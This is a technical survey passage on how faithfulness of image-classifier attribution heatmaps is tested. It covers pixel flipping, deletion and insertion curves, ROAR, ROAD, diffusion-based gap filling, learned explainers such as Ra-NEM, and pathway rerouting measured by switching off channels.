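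Passing the test shows only that a method's heatmaps depend on the network's weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) got gradient × input and relevance propagation to pass by comparing the scores for all classes and setting some pixels to zero. This may have improved the heatmaps, but passing doesn't show that it did. Integrated Gradients would pass exactly as well with every sign reversed, even though the strongest evidence for a class would then appear as the strongest evidence against it. This is because reversing the signs in the heatmaps from both the trained and randomised networks leaves their rank correlation unchanged. To tell the reversed method from the original, one has to keep the trained network and change the image, for example by removing the highest-scoring pixels and checking whether the output falls.

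## Deletion and insertion curves, and the problem of missing pixels

Most numerical tests of faithfulness remove the pixels that a heatmap marks most strongly and measure how far the model's output falls. Because an image can't have empty pixels, removing one means giving it another colour, and the choice of colour can determine which heatmap scores best.

### Pixel flipping

The earliest version of the test came with layer-wise relevance propagation itself. Bach and colleagues took images whose pixels were either black or white and flipped the highest-scoring ones to the opposite value. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended this to colour photographs:

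1. Compute a heatmap for the predicted class.
2. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and sort them by score, highest first.
3. Replace the first square with random colours and record the class score.
4. Continue with the next square, leaving the earlier ones replaced, up to the hundredth.

The result is the average fall in the class score, called the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

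Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and k runs from 0 to L. A larger value is better because it means the score fell early.

Random colours give a slightly different result each time, so Samek and colleagues repeated the process ten times. Testing one image therefore takes 1 + 10·100 = 1,001 forward passes and no backward passes, about 500 times as many passes as computing a relevance heatmap. Two configurations with 5,040 images each took roughly 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores. The hundred squares cover only 15.7 percent of the image, so the test doesn't measure how a heatmap ranks the rest.

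Samek and colleagues compared relevance propagation with a random order of squares and with two older kinds of heatmap. Sensitivity heatmaps show the size of the gradient at each pixel, without its sign. Deconvolution passes a signal back through the network and drops negative values on the way, much as Guided Backpropagation does. They used images from ImageNet and two collections of scene photographs, SUN397 and MIT Places.

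Relevance propagation had the largest AOPC on all three collections, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the αβ rule (α = 2, β = 1). Deconvolution came second, clearly ahead of the random order. On SUN397, sensitivity heatmaps did worse than the random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that the classifier's gradients were unreliable there because it had been trained on MIT Places, whose images are somewhat different.

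Several of them had also invented relevance propagation, but the test does not use the conservation principle, so it gives their method no obvious advantage. A more serious limit is that a high AOPC doesn't show that a heatmap explains why the network chose one class over another. In a photograph of one object, a heatmap can do well by marking the object, whichever class it is supposed to explain. The αβ rule did well on this test, although Sixt and colleagues later found that it produces nearly the same heatmap for every class.

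Samek and colleagues also favoured relevance propagation because its heatmaps compressed to about 154 kilobytes, compared with about 180 for sensitivity heatmaps. File size measures how tidy a heatmap is, and a blank heatmap would produce an even smaller file without explaining anything.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Most later papers use two scores that *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced. For the deletion score, one sets the N pixels with the highest attributions to black, records the probability of the class, and repeats with the next N until the whole image is black. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. For the insertion score, one starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, and higher is better.

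Each curve takes one forward pass per step, plus one for the starting image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so changing 224 at a time takes 225 forward passes per curve, or 450 for both. Changing one pixel at a time takes more than 100,000 passes for both curves. Some researchers save computation by stopping early, after 3.6, 30 or 50 percent of the pixels, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023). Even at 450 passes, testing a heatmap takes more computation than producing it with 50 steps of Integrated Gradients.

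Both scores depend only on how an attribution ranks the pixels, not on the values it assigns them. They therefore can't be used to check whether a pixel with an attribution of 0.3 contributed 0.3 units to the output.

Petsiuk and colleagues used the scores to test RISE, their own attribution method. RISE darkens random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. It needs no gradients, but it took 8,000 forward passes per image for a ResNet-50. The table gives their results for that network on ImageNet. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image.

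| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE ranked first on both deletion and insertion. Part of its lead may come from how closely it resembles the deletion test, since RISE finds important pixels by darkening parts of the image and the test then darkens those pixels.

### A three-feature example

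Suppose an image consists of three patches, A, B and C, and the tester fills removed patches with grey. The class score is 0 with no patches kept, 0.6 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone and 0.1 with C alone. It is 0.7 with A and B, 0.7 with A and C, 0.6 with B and C, and 0.9 with all three.

An attribution that ranks the patches A, B, C gives the insertion curve 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9. Joining the points with straight lines, the area is

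(0/2 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9/2) / 3 = 0.583

The opposite ranking, C, B, A, gives the curve 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and an area of 0.383. The first attribution wins clearly.

Deleting A, then B, then C produces the same images as inserting C, then B, then A, in reverse order. The deletion score is therefore 0.383 for the first attribution and 0.583 for the second. With a single replacement value, the deletion score of any order equals the insertion score of the reversed order. The two scores can still rank orders differently. The order A, C, B ties with A, B, C on insertion, at 0.583, but its deletion score is 0.517 instead of 0.383, because B alone still gives 0.5 after A and C are deleted.

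Now suppose the tester fills the gaps with black instead of grey. The score drops to 0.2 with A alone and to 0.5 with A and B. It rises to 0.4 with C alone and to 0.7 with B and C.

| Order | Curve with grey | Insertion area | Curve with black | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.583 | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.383 |
| C, B, A | 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.383 | 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.517 |

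The second attribution now wins, although the model, the image and both attributions are the same as before. The deletion scores reverse as well.

### What takes the place of a missing pixel

This can easily happen with real images. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white cats. Painting part of a black cat black does not remove the evidence for "black cat" and may even add to it.

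Petsiuk and colleagues had noticed a similar problem. If an oval region is restored on a plain canvas, the network may classify it as a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges, and they report that this raises the scores of all methods. For deletion they keep a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. Both choices are sensible, but they give the two scores different definitions of a missing pixel.

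Sarpong and Commey distinguish three definitions of a missing feature. The first replaces the feature with one fixed value. The second, called marginal, averages the output over values drawn from a reference distribution, ignoring the remaining features. The third, called conditional, averages over values that are realistic given the remaining features. For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels are both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The model is f = x₁ + x₂, the input is (1, 1), and x₂ is missing. With a fixed value of 0, the output is 1. Under the marginal definition it is 1.5, because x₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Under the conditional definition it is still 2, because x₂ must equal x₁.

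None of these answers is wrong. The fixed and marginal definitions involve the input (1, 0), which never occurs in the data. The conditional definition avoids such inputs but does not show that the model uses x₂. Attempts to repair the deletion test face the same conflict.

Deletion and insertion also favour differently shaped heatmaps. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), the epsilon rule of relevance propagation tied for the best deletion score on ImageNet, 0.014, but its insertion score was 0.28. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, with a deletion score of 0.044. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp heatmaps do better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion. It recommends deletion, which starts from the real image, over insertion, which starts from an arbitrary one. Both curves cover the whole range between those two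 images, but a deletion curve is often close to zero after the first few steps, so most of the difference between two heatmaps arises while the image is still largely intact.

### Strange images or lost evidence

A classifier learns from ordinary photographs, and this training does little to determine how it behaves on a photograph full of grey or black holes. Its output may fall because the evidence is gone or because the image looks like nothing in the training data, a problem researchers call distribution shift.

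Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because it was not trained on images with missing pixels. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that classified 76.68 percent of intact test images correctly classified only 0.5 percent of the altered images correctly. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent, recovering all but about 13 of the 76 points lost. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still in the altered images, but the original network could not use it.

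Removing scattered pixels makes an image look noisy, while removing a compact block leaves a hole with sharp edges. One may disrupt the network's output much more than the other, which would affect the comparison of heatmaps. If every heatmap produced equally strange images, the strangeness would lower all the curves without changing the ranking.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed testing heatmaps with networks that have learned to handle missing pixels. In their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the tester computes a heatmap for every training and test image, then replaces the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels in each image with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If accuracy falls steeply, the highest-scoring pixels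 carried information about the class.

The most common methods, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, all did worse than a random choice of pixels on all three datasets and at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge detector. Using SmoothGrad to average the heatmaps from 15 noisy copies of each image didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each heatmap before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance across the heatmaps, did far better than random. Both tended to remove whole objects, but Hooker and colleagues leave open why they work so well.

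Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three datasets at five levels, once removing the highest-scoring pixels and once keeping them, which made 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Every method must also produce a heatmap for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. For Integrated Gradients with 25 steps, this takes about 33 million forward and 33 million backward passes before any training begins. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) uses a smaller version with eight methods, five levels and three repetitions, which still requires 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so the paper reports results only for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images.

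### What a retrained network measures

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test is not the one that produced the heatmaps. This can make a faithful attribution look worthless. Suppose a dataset contains the same feature twice and the original network uses only the first copy. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to that copy. When the tester removes it and retrains, the new network learns to use the other copy and accuracy does not fall. Hooker and colleagues reply that accuracy will drop sharply once all the copies are gone, so testing several levels of removal should reveal the redundancy. However, this would not show which copy the original network used.

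Their own demonstration on artificial data has the same problem. They generated 16 features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label depends on whether z is positive, and a is nonzero only for the first four features, so only those four are informative about it. The noise η affects all 16. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until all 12 had been removed, which they take as proof that retraining gives the right answer.

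But the fitted model does use the 12 uninformative features. They contain the same noise η that obscures the four informative features, and the model cancels this noise by subtracting them. Its weight on an uninformative feature i is proportional to −dᵢ·(d·a)/(|d|² + 0.01), which is generally not zero. Removing the 12 features brings the noise back, so the drop in the original model's accuracy reflects its use of them. A new model can cancel the noise by combining the four informative features differently. Retraining therefore correctly shows that the 12 features are not needed for the task, but a faithful attribution for the original model should give them some credit.

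ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class remains in the data after the pixels chosen by a method are removed. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes AOPC as a test of one particular model and ROAR as more informative about the key features of the dataset. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, applied ROAR to two tables of personal data, one on income and one on credit card default, after averaging the attributions into a single ranking of features for each table. ROAR hardly distinguished the five methods tested, whose areas were all about 0.4 and fell within 0.007 of each other on the first table and 0.009 on the second. The same methods differed far more on individual predictions in artificial data with known correct attributions, with rank correlations between 0.23 and 0.53 on one task.

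ROAR can be misleading even as a test of the data. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace this to negative scores. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves the strongly negative ones until last, and these may lie on the object. Suppose a patch of stripes adds 0.5 to a network's raw score for "tabby cat" and 2 to its score for "tiger", while the rest of the image adds 1 to "tabby cat" and 0 to "tiger". If these are the only two classes, the patch lowers the probability of "tabby cat" from 0.73 to 0.38, so its attribution is negative. After the other pixels are removed, a retrained network can still recognise the cat from its stripes.

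When Cai and colleagues instead removed 90 percent of the pixels in order of absolute score, accuracy after retraining was 6 percent lower than with random removal. Hooker and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Squaring the scores of the basic methods, which also discards their signs, made these methods slightly better than random. The improvement was much smaller than with SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, so signs explain only part of the pattern.

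Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them, and retraining only the final layer of the original network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is 100 times faster than full retraining, and it leaves most of the original model unchanged. Integrated Gradients ranked first in their small experiments, as they had expected from its theory. They count this as evidence for the new test, but this reasoning is circular if the test is meant to check whether the theory leads to faithful heatmaps. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels, with full retraining, and found that it barely separated the methods. On a larger vision transformer, Cai and colleagues found Integrated Gradients almost indistinguishable from a random ranking.

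### Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels

Retraining creates another problem, because a network can learn from the pattern of removed pixels. Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and a good heatmap marks the object. Removing the marked pixels leaves a grey hole where the object was, and a retrained network can answer correctly from the hole's position alone. Accuracy then stays high, so ROAR gives the good heatmap a poor score.

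Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed how strong this effect is in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained a network on only the masks, which are black-and-white images of which pixels a method would remove. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images.

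They describe the leak with mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X tells about Y. Let x′ be the image after removal and filling, C the class and M the mask. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask, and the last is the part of that information that cannot be recovered from the filled image. If every removed pixel is the same grey, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the last term is zero and all the information in the mask's shape counts toward the left side.

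Rong and colleagues therefore fill the gaps so that they are hard to spot. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Because some of those neighbours may also be missing, the method solves for all the missing pixels together as one system of linear equations. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels as exact averages. The method that uses this filling without retraining is called ROAD, for "remove and debias".

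They ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, removing either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels first, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest first and lowest first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
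| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the result for one removal order did not predict the result for the other. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version came last when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, but came first when the lowest-scoring pixels were. With the new filling, it came first in both orders. The close agreement in the last two rows suggests that retraining is unnecessary. Testing one method without it took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR on the same graphics card.

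Tests can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias connected with blurriness in both ROAR and ROAD. One likely cause in ROAD is the way it fills in removed pixels. If a heatmap selects every second pixel of an area, like the black squares of a chessboard, ROAD restores the area almost perfectly from the remaining pixels. A blurred heatmap selects whole blocks, and the surrounding pixels cannot restore their interiors. The blurred heatmap can therefore score better even if the network relied on the same area in both cases.

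Cai and colleagues object that Integrated Gradients explains a difference from a particular baseline, so the test should replace pixels with that baseline. A heatmap with a black baseline describes the effect of turning pixels black, and replacing them with the average of their neighbours tests something else. This is a fair point about what the method is meant to explain, but following it would bring back the black-cat problem, because both the heatmap and the test would treat black as the absence of information.

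### Filling gaps with a diffusion model

Averaging works for small gaps but leaves a smear in large ones. Zhu and colleagues fill the gaps with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a realistic image step by step. Their test, FUD, removes the lowest-scoring pixels first and records the classifier's confidence, which stays high for longer if the heatmap is good.

The missing pixels start as random noise. Each step then changes the image x according to

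x ← x + c·[∇log P(x) − ∇log P(y | x)] + √(2c)·ε

where c is the step size and ε is fresh noise. The first gradient comes from the diffusion model and makes the image more realistic. The second comes from the classifier under test, and subtracting it moves the image away from the predicted class y. Without it, the diffusion model might see two ears and paint in the rest of the cat, giving back the evidence that the test had removed. After every step the method restores the pixels it is supposed to keep. It leaves out the second gradient for roughly the first 5 percent of the steps, since a classifier's gradient means little while the gaps still contain noise.

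Zhu and colleagues checked whether the filled images resembled the classifier's normal inputs, using a detector meant to distinguish altered images from intact ones. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. For a ResNet-50, it was 0.897 on images from the insertion and deletion tests and 0.686 on images from FUD, so the filled images are harder to detect but still distinguishable from real ones.

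Confidence also fell more steadily. On a scale where 1 means that it fell at every step, Integrated Gradients scored 0.22 under insertion and deletion and 0.69 under FUD. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that FUD is more reliable, but it is weak evidence, because a test that lowered the confidence by a fixed amount at each step, whatever the heatmap, would score 1. FUD's method itself tends to produce a steady fall, because larger gaps give the second gradient more pixels to use in pushing the confidence down.

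That push resembles an adversarial attack, a search for a small input change that makes a model give a wrong answer. A fall in confidence under FUD may therefore come from missing evidence or from replacement pixels that mislead the classifier. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such effects would be stronger if they kept only the unimportant pixels, so they do not define the reverse test.

The filling may also restore too much. When the method removed half the pixels according to Integrated Gradients and filled them in, the filled images had an average SSIM of 0.948, where 1 means identical images. Zhu and colleagues report this as a sign of quality. If they compared the filled images with the original photographs, as they seem to have done, the diffusion model had restored most of what the test removed. The conditional definition had the same problem in the two-pixel example, where a realistic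 filling hid the fact that the model used x₂.

Filling one image at one level of removal takes a few seconds on a modern graphics card, while painting pixels black takes almost no time. Zhu and colleagues compared 11 methods on two networks using 1,000 images. At nine levels of removal, that makes 198,000 filled images, which would take about a week at three seconds each. The test also needs a diffusion model trained on similar images, which exists for ImageNet but not for every medical or industrial dataset.

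### Random removal as a control

A simpler precaution is to accept the strange images and compare each heatmap's choice of pixels with a random choice of the same size. Samek and colleagues did this with their random order of squares, and *ICE* (2026) extends the idea to text. It removes the highest-scoring words, then removes equally many random words in the same way, and reports the difference with a confidence interval. If both removals make the text equally strange, the effect of the strangeness cancels. The comparison can also reveal explanations that do worse than chance, which a single deletion score can't.

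Each random selection requires its own forward passes, so using 20 of them multiplies the test's computation by about 21, which is still far less than retraining a network requires. The strangeness of the altered images cancels out only if the random selections have a similar structure to the one being tested. In an image, a compact region should be compared with randomly placed regions of the same shape, since scattered pixels would damage the image in a different way.

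The original scores remain standard despite these faults. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, use the areas under the deletion and insertion curves as main measures when comparing 15 methods. They also point out that one recent method chose its paths using a model trained to predict a combination of these two scores, and that its inventors then used the same combination to evaluate it.

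## Maps trained to score well on insertion and deletion

Two research groups have optimized heatmaps directly for insertion and deletion scores and drawn opposite conclusions. Møller and colleagues trained a second network to produce high-scoring heatmaps and present it as a more faithful attribution method. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025, revised November 2026), Zhang and McMillan searched for a high-scoring heatmap separately for each image and found that the best-scoring heatmaps no longer reflected how the network had classified the image.

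### Training a network to rank pixels

Ra-NEM, the method of Møller and colleagues, adds a small masking network to a trained classifier, whose weights stay fixed. The masking network receives the classifier's internal activations for an image and outputs one score per pixel. An explanation therefore takes one forward pass through both networks and no backward pass. The scores only rank the pixels, so they don't satisfy completeness.

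The area under an insertion curve is the average class probability over all numbers k of restored pixels. Training doesn't need the whole curve, because a randomly chosen k gives the right value on average. Each step works as follows:

1. The masking network scores the pixels, and the method adds random noise to the scores.
2. The method keeps the k pixels with the highest noisy scores and replaces the others with zeros, noise or a blurred copy of the image.
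3. The classifier computes the probability of the class it predicted for the intact image.
4. A backward pass adjusts the masking network to raise this probability.

The mask in step 2 consists of zeros and ones, so a tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged and the gradient is zero. For the backward pass only, the method replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid centred on the score at the cut-off. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at the cut-off and 0.007 five units away, so each step mainly changes the scores of pixels ranked close to k. This is one reason to vary k. With k fixed at 5,000, the order of the first 5,000 pixels would not affect the loss.

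Sometimes no single ranking is best for every k. Suppose patch A alone gives a probability of 0.5, and B or C alone gives 0.1. B and C together give 0.9, while A with either of them gives 0.6. The best single patch is A, but the best pair is B and C. If k is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the order A, B, C averages 0.55 and the order B, C, A averages 0.5. Training then favours the first order, which misses the best pair. The proof that links the training objective to the deletion curve assumes what Møller and colleagues call monotonicity. They note that without it one would have to report a different map for each k, and they concede that the assumption is unrealistic for many models.

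They also derive how many values of k an accurate estimate of the area requires. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent draws, shows the scale. If A is the true area and Â is the average of n random points on the curve, then

P(|Â − A| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

This bound requires 738 points per image to keep the error below 0.05 with 95 percent probability. Drawing without repetition hardly lowers the number, since k can take 50,176 values. Møller and colleagues use six points in training, for which the bound allows an error of 0.55, so it guarantees almost nothing about a single image.

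Training can still work with few points per image because the errors average out over many images. Ten passes over 10,000 images, with six points per image each time, give 600,000 points. On a ResNet-50, one point per image gave a faithfulness of 0.520, compared with 0.607 for six and 0.617 for eight. The appendix describes drawing one k from each of six equal ranges, which is better than six unrestricted draws. Drawing k this way limits the error to 1/6 if the curve never falls.

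### Scores and computing time

Møller and colleagues compared nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers. They defined faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score, so a higher value is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | Vision transformer | Average | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 | 0.294 | 0.008 |
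| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 | 0.092 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 | 12.835 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.004 |

Ra-NEM has the best average and ranks first on three classifiers, but only fifth on VGG16. Its leads over RISE on ResNet-50 and over Integrated Gradients on the vision transformer are less certain, because neither difference reached the significance level that the paper reports for the remaining comparisons. Five further training runs on ResNet-50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the table but still above RISE.

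The choice of filling also affects the ranking here. When both curves used the same filling, whether zeros, noise or blur, Ra-NEM came first on ConvNeXt each time, and RISE ranked above Integrated Gradients. In the main results, which use blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, Integrated Gradients ranks above RISE.

The paper's comparison of Ra-NEM with gradient methods improved by a noise filter called FORgrad is misleading. All the scores are supposedly for ResNet-50, but the unfiltered scores listed for the gradient methods are averages over four classifiers, while Ra-NEM's 0.607 is for ResNet-50 alone. If the filtered scores are also averages, the fair comparison is between 0.407 for filtered Integrated Gradients and Ra-NEM's average of 0.494, so Ra-NEM still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

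The times only make sense per image, although the paper describes them as averages "to generate attributions for the full evaluation dataset", which could mean the total for 1,000 images. If the plain gradient took 0.008 seconds for the whole set, each image would get 8 millionths of a second, too little time for a forward and a backward pass. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) measured 0.251 seconds for one Integrated Gradients heatmap of a vision transformer on the same model of graphics card, the same order of magnitude as the 0.124 seconds that Møller and colleagues list for theirs.

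These times leave out training, which took 866 seconds on average, from 700 for ResNet-50 to 980 for VGG16. With training included, Ra-NEM needs about 870 seconds to explain 1,000 images, compared with 92 for Integrated Gradients and 12,835 for RISE. Its total time falls below that of RISE after 68 images, but below that of Integrated Gradients only after about 9,800. Training requires a forward and a backward pass through the classifier for each of the 600,000 masked images, as many passes as Integrated Gradients with 50 steps needs for 12,000 images. Anyone who changes the classifier has to train the masking network again.

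Schinagl and colleagues had developed a similar explainer, AHA, earlier in 2026. It also optimises the two curves, but it processes the image through a separate vision network and does not use the classifier's activations. Training took 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. They calculate that AHA recovers this time after about 1,190 heatmaps, compared with a method that takes 13.6 seconds to optimise the scores for each image. This calculation uses elapsed time, and adding up the time on all four cards would quadruple the number of heatmaps needed.

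### When a mask contains the answer

Explainers that predict a heatmap in one pass can learn to encode the class in their choice of features. Jethani and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied this problem in systems that train two networks together, a selector that chooses features and a predictor that classifies the input from those features alone. For example, the selector could keep only the top left pixel of every cat and only the top right pixel of every dog. The predictor would then classify every image correctly from the pixel's position, although neither pixel contains any information about the animal.

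A code can also hide a feature that the output depends on. Suppose the output depends on x₂ when x₁ is positive and on x₃ otherwise. If the selector keeps only x₂ in the first case and only x₃ in the second, its choice reveals the sign of x₁, but x₁ never appears in the explanation. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that two well-known selector methods, L2X and INVASE, can still leak information in this way when a feature matters only through the range its value falls in.

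To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, which tests the selected features with a separate model that approximates the data for any subset of features. This check can fail too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes using statistics about which words go with which label to build explanations of text classifiers. These explanations used nothing from the classifiers except the predicted labels, yet EVAL-X did not flag them at any length from 10 to 100 words or word pieces.

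Ra-NEM is safer in one respect, because its classifier is fixed and can't learn to read a code. The leak that Rong and colleagues found in the shape of masks also involves a network that can learn, since it is retrained on masked images. But a fixed classifier may already respond strongly to certain patterns of kept and missing pixels, and a search for high scores can find those patterns.

### Reaching the same answer by another route

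Zhang and McMillan ran such a search for each image. They optimised five nested masks that keep between 10 and 90 percent of the image, adjusting each mask for 100 steps to raise the score of the predicted class. The heatmap is the average of the five masks, so each heatmap takes 500 forward and 500 backward passes, ten times as many as Integrated Gradients with 50 steps.

The resulting heatmaps had by far the highest insertion scores in the comparison, but their top-ranked pixels were scattered across the image. In a sample of 100 images, the largest connected group among the top fifth of pixels contained only 2.4 percent of those pixels on average. Zhang and McMillan explain the high scores by pathway rerouting, in which different internal units produce the class score for the masked image than for the original.

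Suppose a network has two internal units. One responds to a cat's face with strength u, the other to a fine chequered texture with strength v, and the "cat" score is u + v. The original photograph and a masked version that keeps the face both give u = 3 and v = 0. Another mask keeps scattered pixels that form a chequered texture against the filling that replaces the removed pixels, giving u = 0 and v = 3. Both masked images score 3, so the insertion test can't distinguish them. If we switch off the face unit, however, the score for the face image falls to 0, while the score for the scattered pixels stays at 3.

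The measurement in real networks follows the same idea. In the last block of feature detectors, which has 512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50, Zhang and McMillan first find the channels that supported the original prediction. They set to zero whichever channel lowers the predicted class's probability most, then the next one, and stop when the probability has halved. With these channels still switched off, they compute the insertion curve again:

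ρ = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with all channels on

In the two-unit example, ρ is 0 for the mask that keeps the face and 1 for the scattered mask. On 3,000 ImageNet images, the unconstrained heatmaps had a ρ of 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.82 on ResNet-50. All other methods had values between 0.33 and 0.46. When the researchers switched off the same number of randomly chosen channels instead, ρ was about 1 for every method, so the result depends on which channels are off.

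A high ρ could have a more harmless cause, which is that the mask strengthens channels that already helped the original prediction, without activating any unit that was inactive before. Some of these channels stay on because the search stops switching channels off once the probability has halved. The filter Zhang and McMillan designed to prevent rerouting provides evidence against this explanation.

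### Filtering the gradient

The filter, ClipGrad, compares each internal unit's activation on the original image, h, with its activation on the masked image, h̃. Let γ be the gradient of the loss with respect to h̃. The optimiser lowers the loss by moving h̃ in the direction opposite to γ. In its strictest version, called value matching, the filter replaces γ with

γ + |γ|·sign(h̃ − h)

Suppose h = 2 and h̃ = 2.5. If γ = −1, the next step would move h̃ further above 2. The formula gives −1 + 1 = 0, which blocks the step. If γ = 1, the step would bring h̃ closer to 2, and the formula gives 2. The filter lets through only changes towards the original activation, and the factor of 2 only rescales the learning rate.

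A looser version, inactivated binary matching, only stops the optimiser from switching on units that were off for the original image. It doesn't limit how strongly the optimiser can activate units that were already on. The table compares both versions with the unconstrained search on ImageNet.

| Heatmap | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 ρ | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 ρ |
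|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| Inactivated binary matching | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 |
| Value matching | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |

The looser filter lowers ρ almost to Grad-CAM's level, even though active units can still become more active. The high ρ of the unconstrained heatmaps must therefore come largely from units that were inactive on the original image.

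Filtering lowers the insertion score by a quarter to a third but improves the deletion score. The unconstrained search finds pixels that are enough to produce the class, but removing them from the intact image affects the prediction comparatively little. The difference between the two scores, which is the measure Møller and colleagues use, does not show this trade-off. By that measure, the unconstrained heatmaps would still score higher on VGG16, with 0.544 against 0.485 for the looser filter.

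Zhang and McMillan also ran the search on a black image, which contains nothing to recognise. The masks could still draw patterns by blending the black with the average colour. For each of the 999 classes that the network had not predicted, they searched for a mask that made the network predict that class. On a small ConvNeXt, the unconstrained search succeeded every time, and value matching reduced the success rate to 0.1 percent. On VGG16, a version that only prevents active units from weakening still succeeded for 95.2 percent of the classes, which again suggests that the search works mainly by activating silent units.

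### Does Ra-NEM have the same fault?

Neither paper reports ρ for Ra-NEM. There is reason to suspect its maps, because its training objective also rewards any mask that keeps the class probability high, and it ranks individual pixels. Schinagl and colleagues warn that optimising individual pixels can exploit weaknesses of the particular classifier. They therefore train AHA on whole squares of a grid whose size and position change at random, and they penalise isolated peaks. Even so, part of AHA's advantage seems specific to the scores it was trained on. On the same 5,000 images, its lead over the TIS method was 0.151 for insertion minus deletion but only 0.012 under ROAD, which fills gaps from neighbouring pixels.

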